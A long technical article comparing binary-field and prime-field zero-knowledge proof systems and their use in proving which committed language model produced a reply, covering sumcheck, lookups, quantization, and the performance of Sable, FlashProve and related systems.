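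Microsoft's page for *BinarySpartan* (2026) lists six sources of optimizations, and all but one come from work on large prime fields. The exception is a set of lookup tables from Binius64, with an entry for each possible byte. These tables speed up the early rounds of sumcheck by letting the prover handle eight bits at a time. Yet Setty reports hashing rates that match or exceed Flock's. This suggests that once a system stores bits as bits, many prime-field techniques carry over, and a designer doesn't need to build a proof system from scratch for binary fields.

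### Who maintains these systems

An auditor relies on the verifier's code as much as on the mathematics behind it, so it matters who maintains that code.

Irreducible developed the original Binius library. Its *binius 0.1.1* warns that the code "certainly contains bugs" and advises against using it where security is critical. The last update on GitLab's *binary field* page is from September 2025.

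Binius64 has at least partly changed hands, and its licence has become more permissive. An older copy of the *Binius64* documentation names Irreducible as the developer and licenses the prover under the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version as a network service to publish its source code. The current documentation from binius-zk describes Irreducible as the original developer, lists "The Binius Developers" as copyright holders alongside the company, and offers everything under the Apache and MIT licences. An AI company could therefore adapt the prover without publishing its changes. The documentation presents Binius64 as practical for real applications and has no warning like the one for the older library. But Posen, who posts as jimpo potamus, wrote that until it gained zero knowledge, Binius64 was "a demonstration of the performance" of binary fields.

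Three researchers at New York University, Espresso Systems and the proof company Succinct created Flock. They wrote the implementation with the help of coding agents and call it a proof of concept. Rothblum calls Flock a research prototype and advises against using it in production, but says Succinct is looking into bringing Flock's ideas to SP1, the company's system for proving arbitrary programs. The company Fractalyze has written *flock-zorch*, a version of the prover that runs on graphics processors and matches the original's output bit for bit. BinarySpartan is the newest of these systems. Setty, who works at Microsoft, posted the paper in August 2026 and last revised it in early September.

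## Choosing a field for neural-network arithmetic

Bünz et al. and Setty measured their binary-field systems on hash functions, but a neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds the products. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model on which Solberg tested Sable, has 64 layers, each with several large weight matrices. Multiplying the data for 4,096 tokens by one of these 5,120 × 27,648 matrices takes about 580 billion multiplications.

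The network rounds, compares, divides and takes exponentials between the matrix products. These steps are far fewer but harder to write as equations. Prime fields suit the products and binary fields suit many of the other steps, so the choice depends on how much work each part takes to prove.

### Matrix products by sumcheck

Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the prover claims that, modulo 101, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier draws one random number for the rows, say 2, and one for the columns, say 3. By the rule for multilinear extensions, a draw of r gives the multipliers 1 − r and r, so the two rows get −1 and 2, and the two columns get −2 and 3.

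- Combining the rows of the first matrix gives −(1, 2) + 2(3, 4) = (5, 6).
- Combining the columns of the second matrix gives −2(5, 7) + 3(6, 8) = (8, 10).
- Combining the claimed product in both directions gives 100.

If the claim is true, the dot product of (5, 6) and (8, 10) must also be 100, and 40 + 60 is 100. In a large field, any wrong entry in the claimed product would make the two results differ for almost every draw.

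Sumcheck then proves this short sum. The prover sends the polynomial (5 + k)(8 + 2k). The verifier checks that its values at k = 0 and k = 1 add up to 100, then picks k = 4 at random, which gives 9 × 16. The 9 and the 16 are the values of the first and second matrices' extensions, each at a random point. In a neural network, one matrix holds a layer's weights, so the prover opens the weight commitment at that matrix's point. The other holds the layer's inputs, which come from the previous step, and the prover next proves the claim about them. Sable's proof works backwards in this way from the output to the first layer.

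Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix the standard way takes mkn multiplications. According to Solberg, a sumcheck prover using a method Thaler published in 2013 does work on the order of mk + kn, because it only has to go through each matrix to combine its rows or columns. For the Qwen matrix above, mk + kn is about 160 million, and one pass over the output adds about 110 million, compared with 580 billion for the product itself. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, because the combined numbers lie in an extension field, where one multiplication takes many machine instructions, while graphics processors have special circuits for 8-bit products. The prover also has to run the model first.

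Sumcheck also works in binary fields, but it proves sums computed in the field, not in the integers. The dot product of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is 2 in the integers and 0 in a binary field, so a prover who has to show that it is 2 can't use the shortcut unchanged. For neural networks, losing this shortcut matters more than how much computation any single multiplication takes.

### Keeping the integers below the prime

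In a prime field, the shortcut gives the right integers as long as they all stay smaller than the prime. Sable's prime is p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.13 billion. The field represents −1 as p − 1, so a sum that may be positive or negative has to stay below about 1.07 billion in absolute value. Solberg limits the weights and inputs of each matrix product to integers from −127 to 127 and computes a bound for every sum in the model.

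| Sum in Sable | Largest possible size | Below |
|---|---|---|
| One output of a linear layer, up to 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers | 529 million | 2^29 |
| One attention score, 128 products of numbers up to 180 | 4.1 million | 2^22 |
| Attention weights times values, over 4,096 positions | 533 million | 2^29 |

The last row covers only 4,096 positions because Sable splits longer texts into blocks and rounds each block's sum before adding the results. An attention weight can be as large as 1,024, so a single sum over 16,384 positions could reach 16,384 × 1,024 × 127 = p − 1, which is the same field element as −1. The extra rounding is part of the model that Sable proves, so a provider has to round in the same places when it serves customers.

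These bounds depend on the committed weights being between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model by recomputing the commitment, but Solberg says the developer of a model with secret weights would have to prove it once for each release. An auditor should ask for that proof, since without it the prover might have committed to weights that satisfy the equations modulo p but not in the integers. A binary-field commitment that packs each weight into eight bits doesn't need this proof because eight bits can't hold a larger number.

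A larger prime lets each field element hold larger values but makes arithmetic slower. According to Solberg, Anthropic's proof system FlashProve uses the 64-bit Goldilocks prime, while the earlier systems zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 256 bits, so that one element can hold any intermediate value.

### Adding and multiplying integers in a binary field

To prove an integer addition in a binary field, the prover has to write out the carries, as in the earlier example of 3 + 1. If a position has input bits x and y and an incoming carry c, the outgoing carry is (x + c)(y + c) + c, which is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. This formula has one multiplication, so each position takes one AND.

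Because Binius64 constraints can use shifted words, one constraint can cover all 64 positions. If k is the word of outgoing carries, then k << 1 is the word of incoming carries, and the constraint is (x XOR (k << 1)) AND (y XOR (k << 1)) = k XOR (k << 1). The sum is x XOR y XOR (k << 1). The table shows the last three bits for 3 + 1.

| Word | Bits |
|---|---|
| x | 011 |
| y | 001 |
| Outgoing carries k | 011 |
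| Incoming carries, k << 1 | 110 |
| Left side of the constraint, 101 AND 111 | 101 |
| Right side, 011 XOR 110 | 101 |
| Sum, 011 XOR 001 XOR 110 | 100 |

An addition therefore takes about as much work to prove as an AND of two words, whereas in a prime field it needs no constraint of its own. In hashing, for example, Polyhedra's *New speed record in proving Keccak*, a blog post by a company that builds proof systems, attributes much of the overhead of proving SHA-256 and BLAKE to integer additions, which Keccak doesn't contain.

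Multiplication takes many more ANDs than addition. The school method adds up shifted copies of one factor. Since 90 is 1011010 in binary, 100 × 90 is the sum of 100 shifted by 1, 3, 4 and 6 places, or 200 + 800 + 1,600 + 6,400 = 9,000. But the constraints must be the same whatever the secret weights are, so they have to cover all eight possible copies. Forming the copies takes 64 ANDs and adding them up takes about 56 more, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 120. For 64-bit words, the same method takes about 8,000.

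Binius64's constraint for integer multiplication checks the product in the exponent, using the rule that (g^x)^y = g^(xy). In the field of eight elements defined by x³ + x + 1, the powers of the element 2 include all seven nonzero elements before repeating.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

We can check that 2 × 3 = 6 in the integers by comparing (2²)³ with 2⁶ in this field. The second power of 2 is 4, and the third power of 4 is 5, because 4 × 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 5. The sixth power of 2 is also 5, so the claim passes. The false claim 2 × 3 = 4 fails because the fourth power of 2 is 6, not 5.

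Exponents wrap around at 7 in this small field and at 2^128 − 1 in the 128-bit field. The product of two 64-bit words is always smaller than 2^128 − 1, so the only ambiguity is that a product of 0 gives the same power as a claimed result of 2^128 − 1, which is 128 ones in binary. One more check removes this ambiguity by requiring the lowest bit of the claimed result to equal the AND of the factors' lowest bits. If the product is 0, that AND is 0, so the check rejects 2^128 − 1, whose lowest bit is 1.

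The prover builds each power of g by multiplying together g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, leaving out the terms whose exponent bit is 0. A 64-bit exponent takes up to 64 multiplications. One constraint involves four exponents (the two factors and the two halves of the result), so it takes about 250 multiplications of 128-bit elements. *Hashcaster*, an explainer on sumcheck in binary fields, cites measurements by Bagad, Domb and Thaler in which one such multiplication takes about as long as 14,500 multiplications of single bits.

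The SHA-512 example from binius-zk contains only one integer multiplication, so its proving time is almost no help in predicting the proving time for a neural network with billions of them. Rothblum writes that emulating operations foreign to a proof system "carries a steep tax". He is referring to bit operations in prime fields, but integer multiplication is just as foreign to binary fields.

### One dot product in both fields

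Suppose a model has 8-bit weights 100 and −50 and inputs 90 and 120. Their dot product is 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000.

In Sable's prime field, −50 is p − 50. Multiplying by 120 gives p − 6,000 after reduction, and adding 9,000 gives p + 3,000, which reduces to 3,000. With sumcheck, the prover doesn't have to write down the two products. The weights become 100 − 150x and the inputs 90 + 30x, and the prover sends their product, 9,000 − 10,500x − 4,500x². Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 9,000 and −6,000, which add up to 3,000. The verifier then draws a random x and needs only the values of the weight and input polynomials at that point.

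A 64-bit word stores −50 as 2^64 − 50. The first multiplication constraint gives 9,000. The second gives 120 × 2^64 − 6,000, which takes two words: 119 in the high word and 2^64 − 6,000 in the low word. The low word represents −6,000, and the rest of the circuit does not use the high word. Adding 9,000 to the low word gives 2^64 + 3,000, and dropping the carry out of the top bit leaves 3,000.

The difference grows with the length of the dot product. The next table compares the two methods for a dot product of length 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B.

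| | Prime field with sumcheck | 64-bit words in a binary field |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints for the products | none | 5,120 multiplications |
| Constraints for the additions | none | 5,119 |
| Extra witness values | none | 10,240 product words and 5,119 carry words |
| Sumcheck rounds for this dot product alone | 13 | part of one large sumcheck over all constraints |

A designer could shrink the last column by using narrower numbers or packing several into a word. The number of multiplications would stay the same, and a full matrix product needs one such dot product for every entry of its output.

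### Rounding, comparing and looking up

After most matrix products, a quantized network has to scale the results back down to small numbers. Sable does this by dividing by a power of two and rounding. For example, dividing 3,000 by 64 gives 46.875, which rounds to 47.

In a prime field, the prover supplies the quotient 47 and a remainder r, and the constraint is 3,000 + 32 = 64 × 47 + r, so r is 24. Adding 32 makes the division round to the nearest integer. The equation alone doesn't prove that the quotient is correct, because for any false quotient, some field element r satisfies it. With 46, for example, r would be 88. The prover must therefore also show that r is between 0 and 63 and that the quotient lies in its allowed range.

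Finite fields have no natural order, so range checks are awkward. *Spain*, by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, describes the usual method. To show that one k-bit number is at least as large as another, the prover writes their difference as k separate bits, which takes k extra variables and k + 1 constraints.

In a binary field, a number's bits are already available. For example, 3,032 is 101111011000 in binary, and dropping the last six bits leaves 101111, which is 47. Rounding therefore takes one addition and a shift, and comparing two numbers takes one subtraction and checking the top bit.

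Prime-field designers avoid most of this work with lookups, which show that a value appears in a fixed table. To prove that r is between 0 and 63, the prover shows that it appears in a table of those 64 numbers. A table of pairs can represent a function, such as the exponential in the softmax step, which turns attention scores into weights. The verifier draws a random number β, and each pair (input, output) becomes the single value input + β × output. Lookups also help with bit operations, and course notes from ZKDL Camp recommend them for the XOR of two bytes. The notes also report that the machine-learning system Bionetta used lookups to speed up ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, by up to 20 times.

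DeStefano and colleagues consider lookups better than constraints only if the table is small, with 2^8 entries for example, or has algebraic structure. Sable's table has 2^26 rows, but using it is still worthwhile because so many lookups share it. A proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than one per committed value. The steps between the matrix products therefore make up a small share of the model's arithmetic but a large share of the proof, so a field that made them easier to prove would be a real help.

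### Why lookups need a different method in binary fields

The lookup method in Sable is LogUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, describes. To show that the values a₁, a₂, … all appear in a table t₁, t₂, …, the prover states how often each table entry occurs, m₁, m₂, …, and proves that

1/(Z − a₁) + 1/(Z − a₂) + … = m₁/(Z − t₁) + m₂/(Z − t₂) + …

for a random Z. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the values are 2, 3 and 2. The left side is 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 2), and the right side is 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3). Modulo 101 with Z = 10, 1/8 is 38 and 1/7 is 29, so both sides are 105, or 4.

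If the prover had used the value 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5). No combination of the table's fractions equals that term for every Z, so the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random Z. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, keeping numerators and denominators separate. One sumcheck per level proves the additions, and the prover doesn't have to commit to the inverses.

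The method counts occurrences only modulo the field's characteristic, p. If a false value of 5 appears p times, its copies contribute p/(Z − 5), which is 0, and the equation holds as if they weren't there. Haböck's proof therefore requires a characteristic larger than the number of lookups. Even Sable's 31-bit prime is too small for 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2^30, each with its own counts.

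In a binary field, two copies of a false value such as 5 cancel, because 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) = 0. The lookup check would therefore miss every false value that occurs an even number of times. A larger binary field doesn't help, since all binary fields have characteristic 2. Splitting the lookups into groups smaller than the characteristic would leave one lookup per group.

*Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp* (Eagen and Haböck, 2024) repairs the method by giving every lookup a different numerator. After the prover has committed to the values, the verifier draws a random α, and the numerators become 1, α, α², and so on. If the first two lookups are both 5, they contribute (1 + α)/(Z − 5), which is zero only if α = 1. With n lookups, fewer than n of the roughly 2^128 possible values of α in the usual extension field can make all the false values cancel out. The random choice of Z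 adds an error of similar size.

The repair adds one multiplication to each addition of fractions. It also changes the counts from small integers, as in ordinary LogUp, to sums of powers of α, so the prover has to commit to elements of the large field and can do so only after seeing α. This matters little when many lookups share a table, because there is only one count for each table entry. *Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025) presents another variant for lookups that specify the position in the table. It avoids the original problem without the repair and works best with small tables.

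Binius, which came before both, uses products. According to the abstract of its first paper, reproduced in PetraProver's *Bibliography*, its permutation check comes from HyperPlonk and its lookup from Lasso. A permutation check shows that two lists contain the same values in a different order by comparing (Z − a₁)(Z − a₂)… with (Z − b₁)(Z − b₂)… at a random Z. Two copies of 5 contribute the nonzero factor (Z − 5)², so repeated values can't cancel in any characteristic.

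Lasso reduces a lookup to such a comparison using counters that record how often the prover has read each table entry. In a binary field, adding 1 at each read returns a counter to its starting value after two reads. Multiplying the counter by a fixed element instead, like the 2 in the table of powers above, gives a long series of different values.

A later version of Binius organizes whole computations around comparisons of this kind. LambdaClass's *Diving deep into Binius M3 arithmetization using Merkle tree inclusion* calls the format Multi-Multiset Matching. The designer divides the computation into tables, and channels between the tables carry the values that have to match. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* points out that Lasso also suits Binius, because the prover commits to fewer and smaller values, and small values take less work to commit to in Binius.

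### Floating-point numbers

Sable avoids floating-point numbers by replacing the model with an integer version. An auditor might prefer a proof about the original model, which usually runs on 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point numbers. Each of these numbers has a sign, an exponent and a significand. In the common BF16 format, the significand has eight bits, so 1.5 is written as 192/128 and 1.75 as 224/128.

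To multiply 1.5 by 1.75, the processor multiplies their significands, 192 × 224 = 43,008. The result has 16 bits, so the processor keeps the top eight, which form the number 168, and adjusts the exponent. This gives 168/128 × 2 = 2.625. To add 12 and 1.75, it first aligns their significands. Since 12 is 192/128 × 2³, it shifts the 224 right by three places to get 28, and the sum is (192 + 28)/128 × 2³ = 13.75. In general, it must then also find the leading 1, shift again and round.

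Binary fields handle the shifting, aligning and rounding well, although a shift by a secret number of places takes several constraints rather than one. They handle the product of the significands badly, for the same reasons as any other integer product. In prime fields, the product takes one multiplication, but everything else requires bits or lookups.

Floating-point arithmetic also removes the prime field's biggest advantage, the matrix shortcut, which works because integer sums are exact and the prover has to round only once, at the end. If the hardware rounds during the summation, the proof has to reproduce each rounding in the right order, and the number of steps is again close to mkn. Solberg notes that this order changes with the software and with the number of requests the server processes together. A bit-exact proof of floating-point inference would therefore take a lot of computation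 in either field, but the gap between them would probably be narrower than for integers.

Spain, the system by DeStefano and colleagues, proves numerical computations only up to a stated error. Its constraints require |ab − c| ≤ ε for some small ε, instead of the usual ab − c = 0, where a, b and c are weighted sums of witness values. The witness values in Spain are rational numbers. The prover commits to them, the verifier then draws a random prime, and the two parties carry out the rest of the proof modulo that prime. The prover does not need the bits of each number, so a division or a square root takes one constraint.

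Spain was designed to have a prover at most 1,000 times slower than the computation itself, compared with 100,000 to a million times for general-purpose systems. Its developers report reaching this goal "in certain regimes". Their tests include GPT-2, fluid simulations and linear programming. Users must show that small errors in the constraints imply only small errors in the actual operations.

Spain is poorly suited to auditing a secret model because it wasn't designed to be zero-knowledge and it permits some numerical error. A language model picks its next token by comparing scores, so when two scores are nearly equal, the check may accept either token. Solberg objects to approximate checks because one changed token changes all the later ones. Spain's approach also doesn't work in binary fields, because it needs a prime large enough to preserve the size of the numbers, and reducing an integer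 modulo 2 preserves only whether it is odd or even.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Binary fields look most promising for networks whose weights and inputs are single bits that stand for +1 and −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if the bits are equal and −1 if they differ. Computing it takes an XOR and a negation, neither of which needs a constraint. For the bits 1011 and 1001, three positions match and one doesn't, so the dot product is 3 − 1 = 2.

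Counting the matches still requires integer addition. A circuit of one-bit adders can count n bits with just under n ANDs, or about one per term, compared with well over 100 per term for 8-bit numbers. Allowing weights to be zero adds one AND per term to exclude the zeros. If only the weights are this small and the inputs have eight bits, the circuit needs no multiplications, but every term still requires an addition with carries.

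Even with one-bit weights and inputs, the binary-field prover must process every term of every dot product. A matrix product of the size given at the start of this section would take about 580 billion ANDs, which fit into about nine billion 64-bit words. A prime-field prover would use a whole field element for each bit, but with sumcheck it would need only a few hundred million steps on field elements. Each of these steps is much slower than an AND, so we can't tell from the counts alone which prover would be faster.

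## Proving that a committed model produced an output

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a reply while keeping the model's weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting such a proof, which are model substitution and the possibility that an attacker may tamper with the reply before it reaches the user. Two other systems, Sable and FlashProve-Next, appeared in the same month. FlashProve-Next comes from an independent researcher, not Anthropic.

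FlashProve and Sable prove the whole computation, but for an integer version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves random samples of its computation. In all three systems, the provider fixes the function and commits to the weights. It then serves the request, records or rebuilds the computation, and makes a proof for the auditor to verify.

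### Fixing the function

A proof needs a function that gives exactly one right answer for each input. Sable uses the 8-bit integer model described earlier, with its fixed rounding steps and lookup tables. FlashProve also uses an integer function with lookup tables, and starts from a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick released by a third party.

Language models often draw the next token at random, so Sable's function includes the draw. Suppose three tokens have the integer weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, totaling 7,168. A pseudorandom number at 70% of its range then selects position 5,017. The first token covers positions 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,143, so the model has to output the second. The pseudorandom number comes from a hash of the prompt, the weight commitment, the decoding settings and a random value that the client chose. The provider therefore can't pick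 a number that leads to the token it prefers. It could still refuse requests until a client's random value suited it, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

Including the draw takes very little extra work. In a proof with more than 100 billion lookups, it added 304.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that the single token after the window is the integer model's highest-scoring choice. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve doesn't check random draws. According to Solberg, a reply that the provider has cut short also passes in FlashProve, as a shorter reply.

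### Committing to the weights

Sable's commitment is an ordinary Merkle root, which the provider can use for any number of proofs. If the commitment covered only the weights, the provider could still change the model by changing the tables or the scaling factors, so the registry also publishes a hash of every constant outside the weights.

FlashProve's commitment has to hide the weights, which limits how many times the provider can use it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which matches that figure at 24 requests per batch. One graphics processor would need almost five years to prove that many requests, but a thousand processors would need less than two days. A provider who proved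 every reply of a busy service would therefore have to make new commitments repeatedly, and each time the auditor would need evidence that the new commitment holds the same weights.

The commitment in FlashProve-Next fixes the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each prompt, and the rule for choosing tokens.

### Serving the request and rebuilding the computation

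A model generates a reply one token at a time, but a prover can process a finished reply in a single pass. The model's prediction of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model together and check that every token of the reply is the right one. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a reply of 97, this pass covers 4,096 positions, because the last token is not fed back into the model.

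Models process a prompt in the same way before they start to answer, in a stage called prefill, which uses a graphics processor much more efficiently than generation does. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists proving in batches after the fact as one of three choices behind FlashProve's speed. Another is the use of a mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Maverick. Each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the prover's work grows with the roughly 17 billion parameters a token uses, not with all 400 billion. FlashProve also streams the weights from main memory, so a single graphics processor with 80 GB is enough.

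Sable's function is deterministic, so a provider who proves later can rebuild the witness and needs to store only the request, the reply and the client's random value. The rebuilt witness is too large to keep in memory, so the prover goes through the model twice. It computes and commits to each layer's values in the first pass, then proves them in the second, working from the last layer to the first. It recomputes each layer's values when it needs them and never holds more than one layer's witness at a time.

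The auditor of a Sable proof has to see the complete sequence of tokens. Many providers put hidden instructions before the user's prompt. A proof about a sequence that includes hidden instructions proves a different statement, and the auditor should reject it. A provider would have to disclose those instructions or use a system that treats them as committed secrets, as Song proposes.

### Proving times and proof sizes

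The table compares FlashProve's published results with Sable's results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Field for the data | 64-bit Goldilocks prime field | 31-bit prime field |
| Parameters in the model | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 32.5 billion, all used |
| Graphics processor | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest sequence proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
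| Proving time | About 223 seconds for 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 |
| Proving overhead | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB per request | 135 to 346 MiB |
| Verification on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 to 40 seconds |
| Reply tokens checked | One by default | All |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve's reported speed of about 110 tokens per second includes every position in the window, including the prompt. Under the default policy, a batch of 24 windows takes 223 seconds and checks 24 tokens of output, or about one every nine seconds. The optional policy checks far more tokens for the same windows but applies the looser criterion.

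This speed depends heavily on batch size. Razzaq reports 17 tokens per second for a single request, 111 for a batch of 24, and 123 for a batch of 64, a size the developers flag as unreliable on 80 GB cards. An auditor who wants one proof immediately waits about a minute, while each proof in a full batch takes about nine seconds of processor time.

The overheads in the table have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model on eight H100s, and Song specifies that the comparison is with prefill. Generating tokens takes longer than reading them, so the overhead for a request with a long reply would be lower. Solberg compared Sable with a serving program for the same integer model, which takes 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,080 tokens and generate 16 more. A standard 8-bit serving program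 takes only about 1.06 seconds, which would make Sable's overhead about 90, so the two systems are closer than the table suggests.

Sable's overhead for two newer models ranges even more widely, from 17 to 68 times. The low end is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and is partly an artefact, because the integer serving program takes an unusually long 201 milliseconds to generate each of that model's tokens, which makes the proof look fast by comparison. The overhead for 4,096 tokens is 41 times when measured against prefill alone.

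A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 per hour. Putting four such sequences into one proof lowers this to 4.4 cents each, because they share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents, compared with about 18 cents for the four shorter ones together, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones and its share of the work grows with the length. The prover ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, which rules out most requests that contain a long document or conversation.

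Solberg also divides the proving time by the numbers of parameters used and tokens. By this measure, FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds and Sable 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. These figures are close, considering that FlashProve's includes the work of hiding the weights. Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds on its own mixture-of-experts model, partly because the work of computing attention and committing to all 30.5 billion weights doesn't shrink when each token uses fewer weights.

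Proofs of inference were far slower two years earlier. zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, or 30 picoseconds per parameter and token. Like FlashProve, it hides the weights, but it approximates the non-linear steps without fixing how the served model rounds. zkGPT, from 2025, proved the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware and from leaving out zero knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

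Comparisons from before November 2026 are therefore already out of date. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that gives weaker guarantees but was about 15 times faster on Llama-2-7B than the best zero-knowledge proof at the time. Newer systems have improved on zkLLM by a larger factor.

Attestable, a recently launched company, has also published performance figures for proofs of inference, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses. An auditor offered one of Attestable's proofs should ask for the protocol's specification and the verifier's source code, since Anthropic and Solberg have released theirs.

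All the proof systems compared here work over prime fields, including FlashProve-Next, which uses a p³-element extension of a prime field. Their timings therefore can't show how long a binary-field prover would take on the same models.

### What secrecy adds to the cost

If the weights are public, a client can check inference with almost no extra work for the provider. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, in which the server computes the large matrix products and the client does everything else.

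The check starts from random combinations of rows, as in the earlier matrix product example. To test whether y = Mx, the client picks a random row vector e and compares (eM)x with ey. If e has many nonzero entries, computing eM takes as much work as computing Mx, so Merbaum and colleagues use a vector with only a few. Such a vector would usually miss an error in a single entry of y. They therefore apply an error-correcting code to the matrix in advance and to y during the check, which spreads any error over many entries. Anyone can verify the encoded matrix because the code and the weights are public.

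With this method, a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card gets 24 to 33 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model. Merbaum and colleagues contrast this with FlashProve's 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair to FlashProve, which is much faster in batches and needs no computation from the client except verification. But it gives an idea of how much slower an audit is when the weights stay secret. A company willing to show its weights to the auditor, for example under supervision, could choose a check that needs much less computation.

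### The gap between the integer model and the ordinary one

An integer version of a model is a different model, and its output sometimes differs from the original's. Solberg measured the differences on Wikipedia text and on two standard tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The table also includes FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format that providers use to save money.

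| Model and version | Same next token as the 16-bit model | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16-bit | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integers | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, 16-bit | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, FP8 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable's integers | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
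| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's integers | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer models lose at most 1.7 points on either test, which many customers would accept, but the token-level disagreement is much larger. If each token from the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B independently had a 13.7% chance of differing from the original's, the two would agree on a run of 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. Real replies probably match for longer, because a model is usually more certain about its own text than about a Wikipedia article, but they still diverge after the first different token.

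FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but they are for a different model. Anthropic ran no task benchmarks to measure how these differences affect the answers.

A provider therefore can't serve the ordinary model and prove the integer one, because whenever the two disagreed, an honest provider would have no valid proof for the reply it had sent. This is one of Song's main objections to integer models. With Sable, the provider has to serve the integer model from the start. FlashProve's looser policy for stored replies allows some disagreement, but the more disagreement a check allows, the more likely a cheaper model's tokens are to pass too.

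If a company tests the 16-bit model for safety but serves the integer version, a valid proof ties customers' replies to a model that nobody evaluated, so evaluators should test the integer version. Behavior can change more than accuracy does. On the GSM8K problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers with a step-by-step style of reasoning, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. The conversion reduced accuracy little in this test, but nobody has shown that other behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, survives it unchanged.

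Solberg traced some of the loss to individual steps. Storing attention's queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but it would multiply the estimated proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.7 for 16,384. Making the softmax step more precise had no measurable benefit. On Qwen3-32B, the main cause is instead the rounding before the last matrix product of each layer, so a developer would have to repeat this analysis for every new model.

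The results of Merbaum and colleagues suggest that integer matrix products alone don't cause Sable's loss. Their system also converts the weights and inputs of each product to integers, but the client converts back to floating point between products. Perplexity then changes by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. Most of Sable's loss probably comes from keeping the whole computation in small integers, which is also what makes all of it provable.

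Another difference is that the integer function is undefined when an intermediate number leaves its allowed range, so an honest Sable prover has to stop. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 unusual sequences, such as one token repeated 4,096 times, and found none. Someone who knew the weights might still construct one.

### Proving samples of the computation

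FlashProve-Next avoids the integer model by checking small pieces of the original computation. While the model runs, the serving program records the numbers that pass between blocks, where a block is a unit of work such as part of a matrix product. After the reply, a background process commits to the record. Fiat–Shamir then selects blocks at random, with blocks that require more computation more likely to be selected, and the provider proves that each selected block was computed correctly.

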